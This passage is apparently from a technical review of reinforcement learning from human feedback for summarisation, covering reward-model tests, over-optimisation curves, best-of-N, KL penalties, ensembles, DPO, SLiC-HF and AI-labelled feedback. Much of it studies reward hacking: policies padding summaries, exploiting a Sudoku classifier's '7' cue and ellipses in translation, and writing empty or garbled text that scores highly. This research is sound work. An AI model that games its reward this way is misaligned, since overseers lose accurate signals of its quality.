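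OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the policy's summaries rate above the references once length is controlled, but this depends on the length chosen. If the policy's rating kept rising by 0.87 points per 100 characters, it would reach 6.5 at the references' average length of 314 characters, well above their 5.54. If the references were shortened to the policy's 175 characters, their own slope would put them at 5.35, slightly above the policy's 5.25. The first calculation extrapolates a long way, since the policy hardly ever wrote summaries of 314 characters, and it would even put the policy above lead-3.

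### Testing the reward model

An accurate reward model should be sensitive to small changes that affect a summary's quality. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with as few edits as possible. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

They also swapped people's roles in summaries, an error like reporting that the suspect arrested the police. The larger reward model preferred the original summary 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one 92.9%. Detecting these swaps was probably easier than detecting the invented names and job titles that Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier missed, because a reversed role often makes the story implausible.

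Other tests exposed weaknesses:

- When an improvement made the summary shorter, the larger model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. When an improvement made the summary longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time.
- It preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time, although the repetition adds nothing.
- The smaller model usually preferred a reference with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

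The last error probably comes from the data, since most of the dataset's posts are about relationships and many do ask for advice. The bias towards length matters more, because a policy can easily write longer summaries. This bias may be one reason the policies wrote close to the length limit, although labelers liked longer summaries too.

The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with one another when both summaries came from the same policy, which is the type of comparison that matters most in training. For pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model agreed with a labeler 70% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 71% of the time. For pairs from the trained policy, the figures were 62% and 60%. The trained policy's summaries differed so little in quality that labelers could barely agree on the better one, and this limits how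 much a reward model can learn from single judgements.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 gained only about three points. Each doubling of the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

### The cost, and a comparison with written examples

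Training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a lot of the researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues did not have the resources to have labelers spend as much time writing good summaries for supervised training. Their supervised models had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, so some of the policy's advantage over them could have come from better human data rather than reinforcement learning.

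*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) tested human comparisons against written summaries as training data for summarising passages from books, with the same labelers producing both. A six-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. Labelers also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries, so after the first several thousand examples, an hour spent comparing summaries improved the model more than an hour spent writing them.

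Wu and colleagues mainly aimed to summarise whole novels, which labelers could not read for every comparison. They split each book into sections, had a model summarise each section, then joined the summaries and had the same model summarise those, repeating the process until one summary remained. Labelers compared summaries of one piece of text at a time. Asking them to read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. To discourage padding, the researchers told labelers to judge how good a summary was for its length.

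For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Some human summaries also received a 5 or 6, but the average rating for human summaries was much higher. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

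When labelers judge one piece at a time, some errors also fail to lower the reward. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Labelers judged each higher-level summary only against the summaries below it, so a summary that repeated the false proposal would not score lower for it. Reinforcement learning still beat supervised training at the largest model size, but training on every level of the process worked no better than training on the first few sections and their combined summary.

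### An open replication

Huang and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and published their code. They used OpenAI's comparisons, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran each experiment four times. Larger reward models again predicted human choices more accurately (63%, 67% and 69%).

Huang and colleagues' best policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons, so the figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 70% that Stiennon and colleagues measured with human judges. GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often, and the policies wrote longer ones than the supervised models did. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, the policies still won more often than the supervised models at every length.

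The replication also shows how much depends on details that descriptions of the method usually omit. Many programs use the end marker to fill unused space in a batch and then ignore that marker during training, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate filler token instead. They also gave a fixed reward of $-1$ to any summary without an end marker, because the reward model's score is meaningless for such summaries. This gives the policy an incentive to finish within the length limit, which ROUGE had not given Paulus and colleagues' policy.

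The smallest reward model, with one billion parameters, agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, less than chance. Two of the four policies trained at that size moved very far from their starting model, with average log ratios of about 50 and 85, compared with 14 and 18 for Stiennon and colleagues' final policies. These two policies produced text in which whole sentences ran together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred it to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, a log ratio of 85 reduces the reward by 4.25, but the reward model scored this text so highly that both policies still finished with more reward than the others.

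## What happens when a reward is optimised too far

Huang and colleagues' two failed policies earned the highest rewards in their group and wrote the worst summaries. Their reward model was unusually poor, but better ones also fail if the policy moves far enough from its starting point. At first, the reward and people's opinion of the summaries rise together. Later, the reward keeps rising while people's opinion falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

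### Why a good correlation can fail during training

A correlation with human judgement describes the summaries on which somebody measured it, and training changes which summaries the policy writes.

Training selects summaries with high rewards, and a high reward is partly luck. Suppose that the quality of the possible summaries of an article follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward is quality plus unrelated noise with the same distribution, so its correlation with quality is 0.71. A formula from Gao and colleagues then gives

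$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{reward} = r] = r \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}} = \frac{r}{2}.$$

A summary with a reward of 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5, because half of that reward is noise. But a summary with a reward of 4 has an expected quality of 2, so it is still the better choice. This kind of noise makes the reward overstate quality, but it can't explain why summaries get worse.

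Optimising a reward too far makes summaries worse only if the reward's errors grow as the policy moves away from the examples on which the reward was fitted. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer is usually the better one in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. Peyrard and Gurevych had explained the failure of their fitted functions in much the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which training pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

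In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model on its own policy's summaries of TL;DR posts, treating a stronger model's judgements as correct. As the policy moved away from the supervised model, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

### Choosing the best of N summaries

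The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-N selection, which involves no training. A model writes N summaries of a document, and the system scores each with the reward and outputs the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

This procedure also moves the output away from the original model, and the KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank everything the model could write about a document by reward, and let $u$ be the share of its output that scores lower than a given summary. For a random summary, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

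$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With $N = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$. Each doubling of N eventually adds only about 0.69, so large distances require a very large N. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the formula an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two summaries tie, and for a model that always wrote the same summary, the distance would be zero for any N.

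Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare ROUGE with three of their reward models. Their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, which corresponds to a divergence of up to 6.6, and labelers compared the selected summaries with the references. The ROUGE-selected summaries peaked in quality at a smaller N than those selected by any of the reward models, and labelers liked them much less at their peak. Beyond that point, they also seemed to get worse much faster.

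The difference in this comparison must come from what the rewards measure. Every candidate came from the same supervised model, and the scale of the reward has no effect because only the ranking counts. There was also no training to sharpen the model's existing preferences, an effect that Choshen and colleagues suspected had caused many of the gains in translation.

### Weakening the KL penalty

In a second experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies with different KL penalty strengths against one fixed reward model, an earlier version trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

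With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the supervised model and their summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the labelers' preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

Small reductions in the penalty weight $\beta$ let the policy move much further from the supervised model. With this reward model, the divergence was 3.8 at a weight of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05. The most extreme policy whose samples the paper prints had a divergence of 250. For a 48-token summary, that means the policy made each token about 180 times as likely, on average, as the supervised model did.

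Divergence from the supervised model is a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had diverged further. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 14, which best-of-N would need more than three million summaries per post to match. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and every such change adds to the divergence.

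These two experiments are especially valuable because people judged the results, whereas most later studies of over-optimisation use a model as the judge to save money.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different scores agreed with a labeler about two summaries of the same post by the same model:

| Agreement with a labeler (%) | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human feedback |
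|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Longer summary preferred | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Another labeler | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |

Part of the drop in the last column occurs because the human-feedback policy's summaries are similar in quality. But ROUGE falls to chance, and choosing the longer summary does better. Nobody had trained this policy to raise ROUGE, so it had not learned to exploit ROUGE's faults, and its summaries were simply better than the ones ROUGE can tell apart.

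### Curves for the rise and fall

Measuring such curves precisely takes very many human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues simulated them. They treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as the reward. The prompts were general instructions to a language model, not documents to summarise.

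With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. It describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers the true reward, while $\alpha$ describes how fast that reward rises at first. The reinforcement learning curve does not hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

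Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true reward under reinforcement learning would peak at 1.8 when $d = 4.5$, a divergence of 20. At $d = 12.2$, a divergence of 148, the policy would be no better than when it started.

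Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence.

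*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

How much more data would help is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model the quality of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

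$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the others. A system can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant answers that were compared, and the best of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38%.

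Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy. They used general chat prompts, a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, so the returns from extra data clearly diminish, though the exact formula is uncertain.

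All of these curves leave out the mismatch between what labelers choose and what researchers want, which matters for summaries. Gao and colleagues point out that real labelers may introduce this mismatch, whereas their simulated judge is right by definition. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred copied text, so even a perfect model of their choices would have taught the policies to copy.

### Longer and shorter summaries

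Length is the feature summarisers most often exploit. In the table above, labelers chose the longer of two summaries from the human-feedback policy 56% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the longer one higher 60% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 62%. Stiennon and colleagues' 48-token limit left little room to exploit this preference.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the same human comparisons, and its summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, for the same effect. The longest character sequence that a summary shared with its post, allowing gaps, also doubled. Eisenstein and colleagues interpret this as more copying, but a summary twice as long would share more characters anyway.

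How summaries change depends on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded XSum summaries for being entailed by the article, as Roit and colleagues had done, the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case of shortening. The summariser had to write a summary that was faithful to every article in a group of news articles. The reward was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy on held-out examples. After training, more than 90% of the summaries were one or two tokens long or empty. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so it had no examples from which to learn how to score anything shorter. A two-token summary contains almost no claims, so the classifier may have been right to rate it faithful, but such a summary is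 useless to a reader.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Accidental cues

A reward can also depend on a feature unrelated to quality. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this with Sudoku puzzles, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a classifier on a million completed grids, including 500 invalid ones that were labelled valid. Those 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in a 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7.

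A policy trained on this classifier's score soon learned to exploit the flaw. About 85% of its grids ended in 7, and the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A supervised model trained on the valid grids and the same 500 mislabelled ones got 74.7% right, so an error in one label out of 2,000 did much less harm to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning.

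The same thing happened with real human annotations of Chinese–English translations. Experts had marked errors in each translation, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data were outside any marked error. When Pang and colleagues rewarded a translation system for words that a model predicted to be error-free, more than three quarters of its translations ended up containing an ellipsis. In another run, the system favoured the word "conduct", as in parents who "have been able to conduct the campaign day". Banning one cue might therefore just lead the policy to exploit another.

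Neither experiment involved summaries, but summarisation data contains similar accidental patterns, such as the closing question "What should I do?" that misled Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reward model.

### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should help. Suppose five reward models each score an adequate summary 0.5, and score an off-topic summary 2.1, −0.4, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The off-topic summary would rank higher under the first model alone. But its average score across the five models is 0.06 and its median is −0.4, so the adequate summary would rank higher under either measure. If all five models instead score a padded summary 2.1, its average and median are also 2.1, and it would still rank above the adequate one.

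Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on TL;DR with groups of five reward models. They trained the underlying language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons (71.4% on average for the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points). However, when two reward models from different copies scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

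The table shows how often the summary chosen by best-of-N selection beat one from the supervised model. The selection used the average score from the largest reward models.

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 |
| Five reward models from the same copy | 87.3 |
| Five reward models from different copies | 90.0 |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it probably shared some of the others' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the comparisons. PaLM 2's ratings also favoured groups over single models, but they showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge's ratings did. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model can miss the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

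The groups did not prevent the doubling in length, because all five members scored longer summaries higher. On XSum, groups helped only slightly, since every entailment model rewarded short summaries. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of both results. Averaging more reward models brings the policy closer to the one that their average score favours. That is the policy people want if the models' errors are independent and cancel out, but if the models share a bias, the policy acquires it too.

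### Stopping earlier or collecting new labels

The KL penalty limits over-optimisation, but possibly only by stopping the policy earlier as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the true reward depended only on how far a policy had moved. At any given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score without a measurable gain in true reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. In one of Pang and colleagues' translation experiments, repetition remained a problem even with a large penalty.

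Stopping early requires knowing where summary quality peaks, and the reward doesn't show this because it keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues could see the decline only because labelers judged summaries from policies at several distances from the supervised model.

New labels address the cause more directly. When people compare summaries from the latest policy, the reward model can learn that a trick it used to reward is a fault. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

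$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

In the earlier example, a policy at $d = 12.2$ had lost all the true reward it had gained. Replacing the reward model once, halfway, would give it a true reward of 3.4, nearly twice the peak with a single reward model. This calculation assumes that the second stage goes as well as the first. That is optimistic for summaries, because labelers often disagree about a trained policy's output.

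On about two thirds of documents in Ziegler and colleagues' comparison, labelers preferred the policies for which labels were collected throughout training. But a policy can't learn to stop copying from new labels if the people providing them favour copied sentences.

### Giving less weight to doubtful scores

Ono and colleagues change how the policy learns from the reward model, without changing the reward model itself. They use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The sign of a summary's advantage determines whether training reinforces or discourages it, so the worst reward model error is one that gives the advantage the wrong sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip.

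The last step in a reward model multiplies a list of numbers $h_j$, which represents summary $j$ and its document, by a list of weights. If $A_j$ is the summary's advantage and $\bar h$ the average representation in its group, the smallest change in the weights that would reverse the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two summaries both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 0.5 from the group's average representation and the other at a distance of 5. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 1 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.4 and the second becomes −0.5, so training makes the second summary less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. A summary whose representation is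 far from the group's average therefore needs a much higher score to be reinforced.

On TL;DR, Ono and colleagues compared this remedy with three others and with plain GRPO. One uses three reward models and penalises disagreement among them. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO uses a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The table shows how often each trained policy's summary beat the reference.

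| Win rate (%) | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 |
| GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 |
| Three reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 |

SignCert-PO was best for three of the four models. Its lead over plain GRPO was 39 points for the smallest model but only about one point for the Qwen model with three billion parameters, probably because that model's reward model was already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. With the smallest model, plain GRPO's true reward peaked at a divergence of about 100, and that peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final result, so even perfect early stopping would not have matched SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because the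 true reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak.

The group of three reward models did worse than a single one in every column, which seems to contradict Eisenstein and colleagues. They combined five full-sized models, whereas the three here were smaller than the single model to keep the total size comparable. Model size does not fully explain the difference, though, since using larger models in the group did not improve the result for Pythia 1B.

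No person judged any of these summaries. The "true" reward came from an eight-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and from GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. In each case, the same judge labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models, and Ono and colleagues used its judgements to choose every method's settings. The experiment therefore measures how highly each method's summaries score with a judge that the reward model imitates imperfectly. If that judge scores padded summaries higher, a policy that pads will appear to have improved.

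## Training with AI judgements or without a reward model

Training a summariser as Stiennon and colleagues did requires four large networks (the policy, its starting model, the reward model and the value network), a steady supply of new summaries, and thousands of hours of people's time. In 2023, researchers found two ways to reduce these requirements. They could train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, or have a language model make the comparisons.

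### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as PPO training, the average reward minus a KL penalty. With $p_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, the objective for one document can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*\big),$$

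$$\text{where}\quad p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $p^*$, as stated earlier. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

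Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible summary. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two summaries of the same document, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy in place of $p^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\Big).$$

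This loss needs only the probabilities that two models give to existing summaries, so ordinary supervised training can minimise it. The policy also serves as the reward model. Its implied reward for a summary is $\beta \log (p_\theta/p_0)$, which is positive if training has made the summary more likely.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so the implied rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred summary eight times as likely and the rejected summary half as likely, the implied rewards are 0.21 and −0.07. The predicted preference rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.56. For the predicted preference to reach 73%, training would have to multiply the ratio of the preferred summary's probability to the rejected summary's by about 22,000.

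Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the other. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly and confidently get little weight, as in the reward model's loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two summaries, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other summaries, which may not appear in the comparison data.

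Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Stiennon and colleagues' TL;DR comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a PPO policy. Supervised training on only the summaries labelers chose hardly improved on the starting model, so DPO's gains depended on the rejected summaries as well. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points.

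The PPO policy may have been a weak baseline. Human judges preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' policy of similar size to the references about 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 preferred those from Huang and colleagues' best policy nearly 80% of the time. These figures are hard to compare because the judges differed, but they suggest that a better-tuned PPO policy could have closed the gap.

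Both policies did worse on CNN/DailyMail articles, which were not in their training data. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the published highlights 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

### SLiC-HF and the value of fresh summaries

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used a simpler loss with a margin $\delta$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

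With $\delta = 1$, the first term has no effect once the preferred summary is 2.7 times as likely as the other. The second term, the supervised loss on a target summary, keeps the policy close to its starting point without a copy of the starting model.

Zhao and colleagues tried this loss on two sources of pairs. The direct version used OpenAI's existing comparisons, which involve summaries by other models. In the other version, the supervised model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons sorted them in a knockout tournament.

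| Training | Words per summary | Preferred to the reference by the ranking model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 23.6 | 45.0 |
| Supervised, then on the best of eight summaries | 28.3 | 65.4 |
| SLiC-HF, existing comparisons | 41.0 | 82.9 |
| SLiC-HF, the model's own ranked summaries | 37.5 | 85.5 |

Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the checkpoint behind the direct version's result. The direct version's loss kept falling as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Summary length did stabilise when the model trained on its own summaries. They suspect it didn't in the direct version because the existing comparisons contained too many summaries unlike anything their model would write.

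Their experiment shows the drawback of never sampling and scoring new summaries during training. With PPO, a policy that starts padding its summaries at least gets a score for the padded ones, and labelers can compare them in the next batch. A policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons gets no score for anything it writes, so training cannot correct new faults or reinforce new strengths. It also learns nothing from posts without comparisons. Dropping the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either.

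The second version of SLiC-HF recovers only part of this, because all its samples come from the supervised model before the main training begins.

Human judges who saw four summaries of each of 100 posts chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the reference 13% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also compared their 770-million-parameter policy with the actual summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policy, which is about eight times larger. This was a more demanding test than a comparison with a new PPO run, which might be badly tuned. Judges preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time, but its summaries were four words longer on average, and the two systems were about equal once length was controlled for. SLiC-HF's ranking model had 11 billion parameters, so the method had shifted computation from the summariser to the ranker.

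### Replacing labelers with a language model

DPO and SLiC-HF still learn from human choices. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning but replaced the human labels with AI ones, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Their labeller was the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's general-purpose language model. It received instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, and first wrote out its thoughts on their coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers then read off the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2". If $q$ is the probability for the first summary, the reward model's loss is

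$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1),$$

which is lowest when the predicted preference equals $q$. The reward model therefore learns how confident the labeller was, whereas a human choice counts as a certain 1 or 0.

The order of the two summaries affected which one the model preferred. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, for 18% of pairs, while the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first position and the smallest the second. Lee and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a summary gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second, its label is 0.6. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but if a labeller looks only at position, every label is near 0.5 and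 the reward model can't learn from them which summaries are better.

The largest model agreed with human labels 78% of the time and the smallest 63%. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in Stiennon and colleagues' study. This comparison favors the AI because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been highly confident, which are easier to judge.

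The better evidence comes from people's opinions of the trained policies. All the policies were the size of the smallest PaLM 2 model.

| Comparison | Win rate (%) | Estimated at equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels over supervised model | 71 | 59 |
| Human labels over supervised model | 73 | 61 |
| AI labels over human labels | 50 | 47 |
| Labels from the smallest model over supervised model | 68 | 59 |
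| Direct scores from the smallest model over supervised model | 74 | 65 |

The policy trained on AI labels did about as well as the one trained on human labels, and summary length explains more than half of the advantage that either had over the supervised model. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the writer's age, where the policy trained on AI labels did not. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. In a blind test on 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Before the main evaluation, a program had removed stray full stops and spaces that both policies had learned to add at the end of summaries, possibly because the reward models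 scored them highly.

The reward models' accuracy did not predict these results well. On held-out human choices, the reward model trained on human labels was 79.3% accurate and the one trained on AI labels was 74.2% accurate, yet people liked the two policies equally. AI labels collected with a simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%) but a worse policy. Lee and colleagues concluded that the only real way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and ask people to judge the summaries.

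The version in the last row of the table has no reward model. During training, the language model rates each new summary from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 7.1 and the reward is 0.36. People preferred this policy 60% of the time to one trained on the same small model's comparisons, or 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helped because a reward model trained on old summaries goes out of date as the policy changes.

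### Feedback on separate qualities

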